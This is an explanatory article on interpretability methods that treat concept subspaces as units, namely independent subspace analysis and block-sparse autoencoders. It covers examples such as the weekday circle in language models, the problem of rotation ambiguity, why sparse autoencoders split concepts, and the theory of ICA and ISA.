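# Learning concept subspaces as single units: independent subspace analysis and block-sparse autoencoders

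## What does it mean to treat a concept subspace as one unit?

Independent subspace analysis and block-sparse autoencoders are interpretability methods that break down the internal states of neural networks. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Most interpretability tools break a network's state into single directions, ideally one per concept. These two methods instead use small subspaces, such as planes, and assign all the activity within a subspace to one concept.

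A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many vision models process an image as small patches. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for every token or patch, called its activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. These numbers have no labels, so researchers first look for parts of the activation that correspond to something a person could name.

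The usual starting assumption is that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept in the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. Under this assumption, its activation should combine directions for tennis, the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive win. A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct activations. Like a vocabulary, it can be enormous even though any one input needs only a few entries.

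A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary from data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which an encoder computes a code z = ReLU(xW), where x is the activation, W is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then computes the reconstruction zD, where each row of D is one direction of the dictionary. Training adjusts W and D to make the squared error ‖x − zD‖² small, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z, called a latent, has one fixed direction, so its value sets only how much of that direction the decoder adds to the reconstruction.

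Describing each concept by a single amount captures a lot. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, and about 70% of the features in their SAEs of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one. This is good evidence that many single directions are more than accidents of training, but it doesn't show whether some of them belong together as parts of a wider concept. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun illustrate that possibility with a tree, which is still a tree whether it is a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a willow.

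### The weekday circle

The standard example comes from language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need several directions. They grouped the directions of trained SAEs by similarity and plotted the activations each group reconstructed. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one group responded to the names of the days of the week, and its reconstructed activations lay on a ring in calendar order. The months and the years of the twentieth century also formed rings.

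In an idealised weekday ring, the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and day α is at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart, and Sunday is next to Monday. A line can't put Sunday next to Monday and also keep every other pair of neighbouring days together. Real activations are fairly close to this ideal. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B.

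The circle also affects what a model outputs. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then edited the activation at the weekday token, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and replacing everything outside the circle's plane with the average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did.

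Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation for such problems. The later paper *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports a weaker claim. It found that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but computes six months after August by ordinary base-10 addition, reaching 14 and then mapping 14 to February. The two results are compatible if the circle supplies the input month and some other mechanism does the adding.

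Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circular arrangement of months to the statistics of text. How often two months occur near each other depends only on the time between them, including across the turn of the year. For simple word-embedding models, they proved that this symmetry forces the months onto a closed loop whose coordinates are sines and cosines of the date. Large language models show much the same shape. We should therefore expect a circle for a cyclic concept, whether or not the model ever uses it for calendar arithmetic.

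### The additive block model

To give such a concept a single place in a dictionary, one replaces the single direction with a block of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the resulting model of an activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + e, summed over the blocks g in S,

where

- x is the activation, a row of d numbers;
- S is the set of blocks active on this input, a small part of the G blocks in the dictionary;
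- D_g holds the b directions of block g, one per row, each of unit length and all at right angles to one another;
- z_g holds the b block coordinates, which may be negative;
- e is noise, whatever the active blocks do not account for.

Block g contributes z_g D_g. For a sentence about missing a train on Tuesday, S might contain a weekday block, a train block and a few others. The length of z_g, called the block norm, measures how strongly the concept is present. The coordinates of z_g give the position within the concept, which in the weekday block distinguishes Tuesday from Friday. When b = 1, each block has one direction and one coefficient, and the model becomes the ordinary dictionary.

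The sum is sparse only at the level of blocks, so few blocks may be active, but each active block may use all its coordinates. Fel and colleagues justify this by distinguishing which concepts are present, which should be sparse, from where the input lies within each concept, which need not be. For example, a point on the weekday ring generally needs both coordinates.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses the same model in different notation and gives each concept's subspace its own dimension. It also requires any two subspaces to be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of a unit vector from one with a unit vector from the other stays below a small bound. Exact perpendicularity would be too strict a requirement, because the dimensions of all the subspaces can add up to far more than the dimension of the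 activation. Researchers call this superposition. It does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once and their subspaces barely overlap.

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that "linear representation" had combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition and that a feature grows stronger by scaling. The block model drops the first claim and keeps the second, which Olah considered the deeper of the two. The block model is still a hypothesis about activations, and Fel and colleagues present it as one.

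### One parameter, several dimensions

A concept's contributions need not fill its subspace. They trace a curve or surface inside it, called the concept manifold, which can have a lower dimension than the subspace. A circle is one-dimensional because one angle fixes a point on it, but the smallest subspace that contains it is a plane. A helix, the shape of a corkscrew, is also one-dimensional because the distance along it fixes a point, but it spans three dimensions. The block model builds contributions as weighted sums of directions, so b has to match the dimension of the subspace rather than the manifold.

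A concept described by a single number can take up several dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found the directions along which these averages vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. The averages trace a curve that resembles a helix in the first three directions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. Gurnee and colleagues describe using six dimensions as a compromise, since 150 perpendicular directions would waste space and a single line would not keep the counts distinct enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, likewise found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix.

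Even the weekdays may need more than a two-dimensional plane. The loops that Karkada and colleagues derive also contain waves with smaller amplitudes that complete two or three cycles for each cycle of the calendar. Seven evenly spaced days allow three sine and cosine pairs, which span six dimensions, and the familiar circle is the pair with the largest amplitude. The ring's position also matters, because a linear subspace passes through the origin, and a ring whose plane misses the origin therefore spans three dimensions. Engels and colleagues saw something similar. The leading direction in their clusters was an intensity that also set the ring's radius, and they suggested thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

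The block model assumes that each concept has few parameters and, as Fel and colleagues state explicitly, that its manifold fits into a low-dimensional subspace. The second condition is needed because a one-dimensional curve can span hundreds of directions, too many for a small block to hold.

### The rotation ambiguity

Suppose the weekday subspace is a plane and a method has found it. The block then has two perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂. At α = 1, Tuesday has coordinates (0.623, 0.782), so it contributes 0.623 d₁ + 0.782 d₂.

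Now turn the two directions by 30 degrees within their plane. The new ones are

d₁′ = 0.866 d₁ + 0.5 d₂

d₂′ = −0.5 d₁ + 0.866 d₂

and Tuesday's coordinates become (0.931, 0.365). Multiplying out 0.931 d₁′ + 0.365 d₂′ gives, up to rounding, 0.623 d₁ + 0.782 d₂ again. The coordinates have changed and the contribution has not.

In matrix form, the turn is a 2×2 matrix Q with rows (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.866), and

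z_g D_g = (z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The same holds for every rotation or reflection Q and for blocks of any size. For Tuesday, three choices of basis compare as follows.

| Basis turned by | Tuesday's coordinates | Block norm | Sum of absolute coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0.623, 0.782) | 1 | 1.405 |
| 30° | (0.931, 0.365) | 1 | 1.296 |
| 51.4° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

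With the basis turned by 51.4 degrees, the first direction looks like a detector for Tuesday. In the unturned basis it looks like a detector for Monday, and other turns produce the same effect for the other days. Reconstruction error is the same for all of these bases, because the subspace's contribution to the reconstruction doesn't change. A penalty on the sum of absolute coordinates, which many SAEs use, does change as the basis turns, as the last column shows, so it favors some bases over others. Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty meant for the concept itself should not depend on the basis, and of the usual penalties, only the block norm meets that condition.

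Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B to place month arithmetic on ideal circles. Each plane was fixed only up to rotation and reflection, so before training they had to rotate the ideal circle to best match the model's own points.

Ordinary SAEs may have a version of the same problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random starting points. Many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, but the directions in that unstable group spanned much the same subspace each time. They interpret this to mean that each run learns a different basis for the same subspace. This is plausible, but the shared subspace had an effective dimension about 60% of that of the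 whole activation space, so the result doesn't show that small, concept-sized planes recur.

A subspace can therefore be a real feature of the network even when no particular basis for it is. Something other than reconstruction might still single out a basis. For example, there might be a few especially natural ways for the concept to vary. Olah left that question open in the note for Anthropic.

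### One concept, or several side by side

Any two directions span a plane, even the directions for tennis and England, so a plane does not necessarily represent a single concept. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible if, informally, no shift or rotation of the axes can split it into smaller features that vary independently of each other or never occur together.

Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place. If knowing one doesn't help predict the other, two separate features describe the place just as well. Their example of parts that never occur together is dog breeds, where each breed has its own axis and only one axis is in use at a time. The ideal weekday ring cannot be split in either way. Its coordinates satisfy z₁² + z₂² = 1 however the axes are rotated, so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The days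 also can't be divided into some that use only the first axis and others that use only the second, because two perpendicular lines cross a circle in at most four points and there are seven days.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this definition concerns the statistics of activations, not how the network uses them. They turned it into numerical scores, described in the section on reading a learned subspace, because real data meet the definition only to a degree.

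### Finding the subspaces and making sense of them

Treating the subspace as the unit removes the need to choose a basis, but the subspaces still have to be found from activations in which many concepts overlap, without knowing in advance which are present. Dalili and Mahdavi divide this problem into two tasks, identifying the active blocks for a given input and identifying the subspaces themselves. Each is hard to do without the other. An ordinary SAE often avoids the problem by splitting one concept across several latents.

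Finding a subspace can leave much of the work of interpreting it undone, as the weekday plane shows. Olah suggested in 2024 that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour treating the week as one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues saw phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift toward the next day. But when Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times, they found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, about as large as those produced by irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy". Moving the activation halfway to the neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

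Activations for sentences expressing hesitation between two days did not fill the gap either. They stayed close to the direction of one day or the other, but their distance from the centre of the ring shrank by 21 to 27%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the plane contains seven separate states arranged in a circle, with little meaning in the arcs between them. They do not call the circle spurious, and a concept with only seven values may be an unusually discrete case. But it would be a mistake to interpret the arcs as times of day.

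## Why do single-direction dictionaries split a concept?

Two perpendicular directions span the weekday plane. ReLU rules out negative codes, so an ordinary SAE would need a latent for each end of each axis, but these four could represent every day with at most two active at a time. Trained SAEs often spread such a concept over more latents, and Engels and colleagues gave an informal reason in 2024. A day between the two axes needs two active latents, which both add to the sparsity penalty, while a latent that points straight at that day can represent it alone. A large dictionary can therefore lower its penalty by holding many directions in the same plane, each for a narrow range of angles.

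Dalili and Mahdavi made the argument precise in two theorems. One gives the number of directions a dictionary needs when it can use only a few of them per concept on each input. The other shows that extra directions lower a common sparsity penalty even when the dictionary already contains a basis for the plane.

### Counting the directions

Suppose a concept can contribute any point on a circle of radius t, and the dictionary may use only one direction for it on each input. With the best possible coefficient, a direction at an angle θ to the point leaves an error of t sin θ. To keep the error at or below 0.1t, θ must be at most 5.74 degrees, so each direction covers a sector 11.48 degrees wide. If the coefficient may be negative, each direction also covers the opposite sector, so the dictionary needs 16 directions (180/11.48 is about 15.7). With nonnegative codes, it needs 32.

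| Allowed error | Lines, codes of either sign | Directions, nonnegative codes | Directions in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 5% | 32 | 63 | 2 |
| 1% | 158 | 315 | 2 |

The block reconstructs every point on the circle exactly, so its cost stays at two whatever the allowed error.

In the general theorem, the concept's subspace has dimension d_c, and the dictionary may use up to k directions for the concept on each input. If k is smaller than d_c, then reconstructing every point to within an error ε takes at least

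N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d_c − k)/k)

directions, where C depends on d_c, k and the range of directions the concept fills, but not on ε. The proof compares areas on the sphere of radius t. Any k directions span a subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band, whose area shrinks in proportion to (ε/t)^(d_c − k) or faster. A dictionary of N directions offers at most kN^k such bands. Together they have to cover a patch of fixed area, so N^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d_c − k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

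For the circle with k = 1, the exponent is 1, which is why halving the error doubles the number of lines. For a concept with 16 dimensions, the exponent is 15 when k = 1, 3 when k = 4 and 1 when k = 8. At 10% error, the bound is then C times 10¹⁵, 1,000 and 10 respectively, with a different C in each case. Once k reaches 16, the bound vanishes because any basis of the subspace reconstructs the concept exactly. The theorem therefore limits how small the dictionary can be when k is small, but it doesn't show that an SAE has to keep k small. An SAE with 64 active latents can easily use two of them for the weekday.

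The bound also assumes that the concept fills a continuous patch of directions, which may not be true of weekdays. If the weekday plane contains only seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded for Llama-3.1-8B, then seven latents with one direction each reconstruct them exactly, and allowing less error doesn't require more latents. The bound applies better to something like colour, where hue can take any value.

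Other active concepts weaken the bound further. Dalili and Mahdavi extend it to sums of concepts by replacing ε with ε + η + μst, where η bounds the noise, μ is the largest overlap between two concept subspaces, and s is the number of active concepts. With no noise, four active concepts and an overlap of 0.05, the extra term is 0.2t. A 10% requirement then enters the bound as 30%, which cuts the guaranteed minimum for a circle to a third.

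A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows how much the budget matters. Each activation was the sum of four of 256 concepts, whose subspaces had 1 to 16 dimensions. The experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. For each concept, the researchers counted the latents that supplied 90% of its reconstruction.

With 64 active latents, a four-dimensional concept took 8.1 latents on average and a 16-dimensional one took 31.8. That is about two per dimension, as expected if each axis needs a latent at both ends. With 32 active latents, the four-dimensional concepts still took 8.0, but the 16-dimensional ones took 646.8. Even with the extra latents, the share of variance explained inside the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. Concepts with 12 dimensions took only 22.7 latents, although 32 active latents shared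 among four concepts leaves only eight each. Presumably smaller concepts active at the same time used less than their share. In this experiment, splitting was a problem for large concepts when few latents could be active, and most concepts were unaffected.

### The L1 penalty

The second theorem concerns SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute values of the codes. For an activation x and a dictionary D, the loss with the best available code is

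min over z of ½‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take an input of length 1 that lies at 45 degrees between the two basis directions, and let λ = 0.1. Its coordinates are (0.707, 0.707). The best code shrinks each coordinate by λ, to 0.607, because at that point any further shrinking would add more error than it saves in penalty. Now add a third direction along the diagonal. It can represent the input alone, with a code of 0.9.

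| Dictionary | Reconstruction term | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis only | ½(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.010 | 0.1 × 1.214 = 0.121 | 0.131 |
| Basis plus diagonal | ½(0.1²) = 0.005 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 0.095 |

The basis already spans the plane, so the new diagonal direction doesn't let the dictionary express anything new. Most of the saving comes from the penalty, which depends on the choice of basis, just as the sum of absolute coordinates did for Tuesday. The diagonal lowers the loss on some inputs, but not on those that lie along a basis direction, which already have a loss of 0.095. It doesn't raise the loss on any input, because the code can leave the new latent at zero.

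Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for a subspace of any dimension. When every coordinate of the input exceeds λ in absolute value, the best basis code leaves an error of exactly λ along each basis direction. A new latent stays at zero only if the dot product of its direction with this error is at most λ. For a new unit direction with basis coordinates c, and inputs whose signs match those of c, the dot product is λ‖c‖₁. This is larger than λ, making the new latent active, unless the new direction lies along a basis direction. In the example, the diagonal latent becomes active for every input between 5.7 and 84.3 degrees.

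The theorem guarantees a saving of at least (λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)² on each such input. For the diagonal, this is about 0.0009, far below the 0.036 in the table, because the proof keeps the old codes fixed and adds only a little of the new latent.

A further theorem covers dictionaries of fixed size. If a dictionary consists of the true basis plus spare copies of its directions, and λ is below t/√d_c, then rotating one copy towards the diagonal lowers the average loss as soon as the rotation begins. Such a dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the loss.

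These results assume a single concept in isolation, inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and the best possible code for each input. They show that the loss falls as a dictionary moves away from the basis, but they don't show where training ends up. The June 2026 version of the paper claimed that the objective drives any trained dictionary to exponentially many directions, but the latest version no longer claims that training must end in a fragmented dictionary.

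The L1 result also doesn't apply to TopK training, which doesn't penalize the magnitude of a code. If two latents are available for the concept, the basis reconstructs the 45-degree input perfectly, so adding the diagonal doesn't improve reconstruction. The diagonal helps only when it frees a latent for another concept, so its benefit again depends on the limit on active latents.

Published SAEs show some redundancy, though far less than exponential. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of two SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, then divided the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. The true ratios could be higher, because the clusters may miss parts of a concept that point in very different directions.

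Penalizing the block norm removes the advantage of splitting the concept. A block with the same two basis directions can shrink the 45-degree input to length 0.9 without changing its angle, for a loss of ½(0.1²) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.095. The loss is the same at every other point on the circle, so adding a diagonal direction would not reduce it. Dalili and Mahdavi's own method, SASA, instead limits the number of active blocks, and they prove a matching result that one block is the best solution for a single concept.

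### What trained SAEs do with a curve

Bhalla and colleagues asked how SAEs represent concept manifolds in practice, and distinguished three arrangements. In capture, a small fixed group of latents, no more than the subspace has dimensions, reconstructs the whole manifold. In shattering, each latent covers a different part of the manifold, so moving along it means switching from one latent to the next. Bhalla and colleagues compared these latents to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the sets active at different points overlap heavily, but no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

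| Arrangement | Latents used | Which are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the subspace has dimensions | The same group on every input |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few, each on its own stretch |
| Dilution | Many more | Large overlapping sets that change along the manifold |

All three can reconstruct activations well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't reveal which one an SAE has learned.

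Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised procedure for choosing latents captures a concept if k dictionary directions span the concept's k-dimensional subspace, the SAE reconstructs well, and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a plane, every pair of directions must have a cosine below 1/3. The 16 lines of the circle example do not meet this condition, since neighbours are 11.25 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.98. The theorem therefore applies to dictionaries that have not already split the concept, but it does not show whether training produces them.

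The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, differing mainly in how they enforced sparsity. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the researchers analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, such as colour, temperature, age, year or weekday, they ranked the decoder directions by how well they explained the concept's variation. They then measured how well the codes of the top few directions alone reconstructed the concept.

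Reconstruction continued to improve well past the dimension of the concept's subspace before it levelled off. Bhalla and colleagues therefore place current SAEs in the dilution regime. Their test uses the codes that the SAE computes, so it measures whether a small group of latents reconstructs the concept with those codes, rather than whether it could with better ones. Two directions might span a plane exactly and still score badly if the SAE uses other latents for some angles in that plane.

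Individual latents mostly responded to limited regions of a manifold. On the weekday manifold, they were selective for particular days. On the year manifold, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Splitting years this way isn't clearly a failure, because the last digit and the decade are both meaningful parts of a year, and someone studying how a model handles dates might prefer them to a single block.

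The fragments also varied between SAEs. Decoder directions from different SAEs matched poorly, but the codes agreed strongly when Bhalla and colleagues compared them only on inputs from one manifold. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents span much the same subspace in each training run. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that splitting also explains other known problems with SAEs. Increasing one local latent can push an activation off the manifold instead of along it, and an explanation of that latent covers only one stretch of the concept. Both accounts are plausible, but they are interpretations that the paper doesn't test separately.

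### Regrouping latents after training

One remedy for a split concept is to group the SAE's related directions without changing the SAE itself. Engels and colleagues found their weekday circle this way. They measured the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, linked the pairs above a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also grouped the directions using spectral clustering. They then searched each cluster's reconstructions for shapes that could not be broken down into smaller features.

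This works well on a finely split circle. In the example with 16 lines, each direction is very similar to its neighbours, so a chain of links joins even directions at right angles. On GPT-2, the method produced 1,000 clusters. A score for how hard each cluster was to break into smaller features ranked the weekdays 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. That score combines two measurements, and combining them differently dropped the months to 105th, so the ranking is useful for narrowing a search but not for deciding which clusters are real.

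The plane recovered by clustering also affected the model. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues changed the weekday by moving activations within this plane. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one, where a more negative number means a stronger change. The gap averaged −2.01, against −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to weekday prompts. When they used both subspaces from layer 8 in layer 6, the gap was −2.32 for the clustered plane and only 0.03 for the fitted circle. So regrouping can recover a subspace that is useful beyond the layer it came from.

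Still, they found few interpretable clusters beyond the calendar examples and did not know why. They might have failed to recognise some, the clustering might have been too weak, most such concepts might need more than two dimensions, or few such concepts might exist.

Similarity of direction has a more basic weakness, which Bhalla and colleagues point out. An SAE that captures a plane compactly uses directions that may be perpendicular, with a cosine of zero, and clustering then separates them. The method finds a concept most easily when the SAE has split it finely. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active. They record each latent i as s_i = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, a model from physics originally used for interacting magnets:

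p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others. This matters because two latents can often be active together only because both tend to accompany a third.

The sign of the coupling helps identify the arrangement. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive couplings, while latents that shatter it have negative ones because they exclude each other. Dilution gives a mixture of both. The method therefore groups latents by coupling strength, regardless of sign. It then checks whether the codes in each group vary mainly along a few directions, as they should if the group represents a low-dimensional manifold. On synthetic data with known manifolds, the groups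 matched the true groups at suitable sparsity levels.

In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but decoder cosine similarity did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated them about as well as Ising couplings. This test was small, using only three latents per concept, which the researchers had selected with the help of labels. The full procedure, which needed no labels, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias on an SAE with 32,768 latents. It also found a new group that tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

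Regrouping is the main alternative to learning blocks directly. It works on existing SAEs, and each group's size can be chosen to fit the data. But its results depend on how the SAE happened to divide the concept. Dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, is the hardest case because the mixed couplings don't form clear communities. Some latents respond to several concepts, which blurs the statistics and means they don't belong in any single group. For these reasons, Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround until better methods exist.

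A block-sparse autoencoder groups directions into blocks from the start of training, but researchers have to train a new dictionary and choose a block size before they know how many dimensions each concept needs.

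## How do independence-based methods find subspaces?

Independence-based methods work directly on the activations, so unlike regrouping, they don't need a trained SAE. They look for subspaces that are statistically independent, meaning that the coordinates in one don't help to predict the coordinates in another. The weekday plane would qualify if knowing the day didn't help to predict what the other subspaces represent, such as the tense of the sentence or its position in the document.

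The approach comes from signal processing, and its simplest form is independent component analysis (ICA). In *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja introduce it with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, so x = As, where x is a column of the recordings, A is the matrix of weights and s is a column of the voices. ICA estimates A and s from x alone by assuming that the voices are independent.

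ICA usually starts by whitening the data, which means transforming it so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This leaves only a rotation to find. Correlations can't identify it, because whitened data stays white under any rotation. As De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation and determines the rotation.

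ICA looks for the rotation that makes the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies as small as possible, where entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is. For example, two independent signals that are each spread evenly over a range, with variance 1, have an entropy of 1.242 nats each (the unit for natural logarithms). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees mixes them and raises the entropy of each coordinate to 1.396, so the sum rises from 2.485 to 2.792. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the pair taken together, which stays at 2.485. The difference, 0.307, is the mutual information between the new coordinates, or how much each one reveals about the other. The search fails if both signals follow a normal distribution, because then every rotation gives the same sum.

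### Sources with several dimensions

The weekday ring doesn't fit this model because its two coordinates stay dependent under any rotation of the basis, even when they are uncorrelated. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) extended ICA to sources with dependent coordinates. He first showed that the ordinary model has a unique solution if each component is described by the line on which its contributions lie. He then generalized these lines to planes and larger subspaces. He illustrated the idea with a heart recording from a pregnant woman, in which the mother's heartbeat took up two dimensions and the fetus's one.

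The method is now usually called independent subspace analysis (ISA). It keeps the equation x = As but divides s into vectors s¹, …, s^M, which are independent of each other. The coordinates inside each vector may depend on one another in any way. Written out,

x = A₁s¹ + A₂s² + … + A_M s^M,

where A_m holds the columns of A that multiply s^m. Those columns span the m-th subspace. This is the additive block model with columns in place of rows and no noise. ISA doesn't require sparsity, so every source may contribute to every input.

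To recover the sources, ISA learns an unmixing matrix W and computes y = Wx. After whitening, W can be orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects the data. At best, ISA recovers the sources up to their order and the rotation ambiguity (a rotation or reflection inside each subspace). The section on uniqueness covers when these are the only ambiguities.

The objective is the mutual information between the estimated sources,

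I(y¹, …, y^M) = Σ H(y^m) − H(y),

where H is entropy. An orthogonal W leaves H(y) unchanged, so ISA only has to minimise the sum of the entropies of the subspaces. The difficulty is that H(y^m) is the entropy of a whole vector, which is much harder to estimate from samples than the entropy of a single number.

### Learning from the energy in each subspace

One way around this difficulty is to assume a shape for the distribution of each source. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (2000), Hyvärinen and Hoyer assumed that a source's probability depends only on its length.

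1. Whiten the data.
2. Start with a random orthogonal W and assign its rows to blocks of a fixed size.
3. For each input x and each block j, compute the energy e_j = Σ (w_i·x)², summing over the rows w_i in the block. This is the square of the block norm.
4. Adjust W to increase the average of Σ_j log p(e_j), where p gives the assumed probability density of a source with that energy.
5. Make W orthogonal again and return to step 3.

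The full log-likelihood also contains log|det W|, which is zero when W is orthogonal. A standard choice for sparse sources is log p(e) = −α√e plus a constant. Maximising the likelihood then means minimising the average sum of the block norms, the same penalty that removed the advantage of splitting in the previous section. Here, minimising it determines a rotation of the whole space instead of an overcomplete dictionary.

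Suppose there are two concepts and two blocks, and an input contains only one of the concepts, with length 1. If one block holds the whole concept, the block norms add up to 1. If the blocks are misaligned and each gets half the energy, the norms add up to 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414, so the penalty favours the correct blocks. But if both concepts are active with length 1, the correct blocks give a sum of 2, the largest possible for an input with that energy. This version of ISA therefore needs sources that are often near zero, although the general ISA model doesn't.

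Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied ISA to patches of natural images, using four-dimensional subspaces. Olshausen and Field had shown in 1996 that searching such patches for single directions that are sparse and independent produces filters for short edges and bars. These filters resemble simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge with a particular orientation and location. With ISA, the filters in a subspace mostly shared an orientation and location but differed in phase, meaning where the light and dark stripes fell. The norm of a patch's projection onto the subspace therefore stayed nearly constant when the stripes shifted slightly, as does the response of complex cells in the visual cortex.

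For example, if two filters have stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, a pattern with phase φ produces responses of cos φ and sin φ. The norm of these responses is 1 for every φ, so it shows that the pattern is present, and the angle gives its phase, much as in a weekday block.

Some of this invariance is built into the method, since a block's norm doesn't change when its coordinates rotate. The way the method grouped filters is more informative, because rotating the coordinates in a learned block corresponded roughly to shifting an edge, even though the objective has no term for shifts. The main limitation is that the researcher has to choose one block size in advance and use it for every source.

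### Running ICA first and grouping afterwards

Another approach ignores the subspaces at first. One runs ordinary ICA, even though its assumption is false, and then sorts the resulting components into groups. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, credit Cardoso with first noticing that this often works. They explain it by rewriting the ISA objective as

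I(y¹, …, y^M) = I(all single coordinates) − Σ_m I(coordinates within y^m).

ICA makes the first term small. Grouping then makes the second term large by placing dependent coordinates together, without changing the coordinates. Optimising the two terms of a difference one after the other doesn't generally minimise the difference, so it is surprising that this shortcut works.

In 2006, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, gave a condition under which it does. Part of their motivation was practical, since earlier computer studies had found that ICA followed by grouping sometimes gave better results than algorithms built for ISA. The theorem requires each source s, with coordinates s₁, …, s_d, to satisfy

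H(Σ w_i s_i) ≥ Σ w_i² H(s_i)

for every set of weights whose squares add up to 1. The left side is the entropy of the source's projection onto a slanted direction. The right side is a weighted average of the entropies along its own axes. The condition therefore says that no slanted projection may be more predictable than this average. It is enough for the condition to hold in one basis of each subspace, because ISA doesn't fix the basis anyway.

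The proof compares the true coordinates with those from any other rotation W. Each row of W mixes one projection from each source. The sources are independent, so a standard result called the entropy power inequality implies that the entropy of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of these projections. The condition then gives a similar lower bound for each projection in terms of the source's own coordinates. Together, the two steps give

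H(y_i) ≥ Σ_j W_ij² H(s_j).

The squared entries in each column of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1, so summing over i gives Σ H(y_i) ≥ Σ H(s_j). The true coordinates therefore minimize the ICA objective, and only their grouping remains to be found. The argument also holds for sources of different dimensions.

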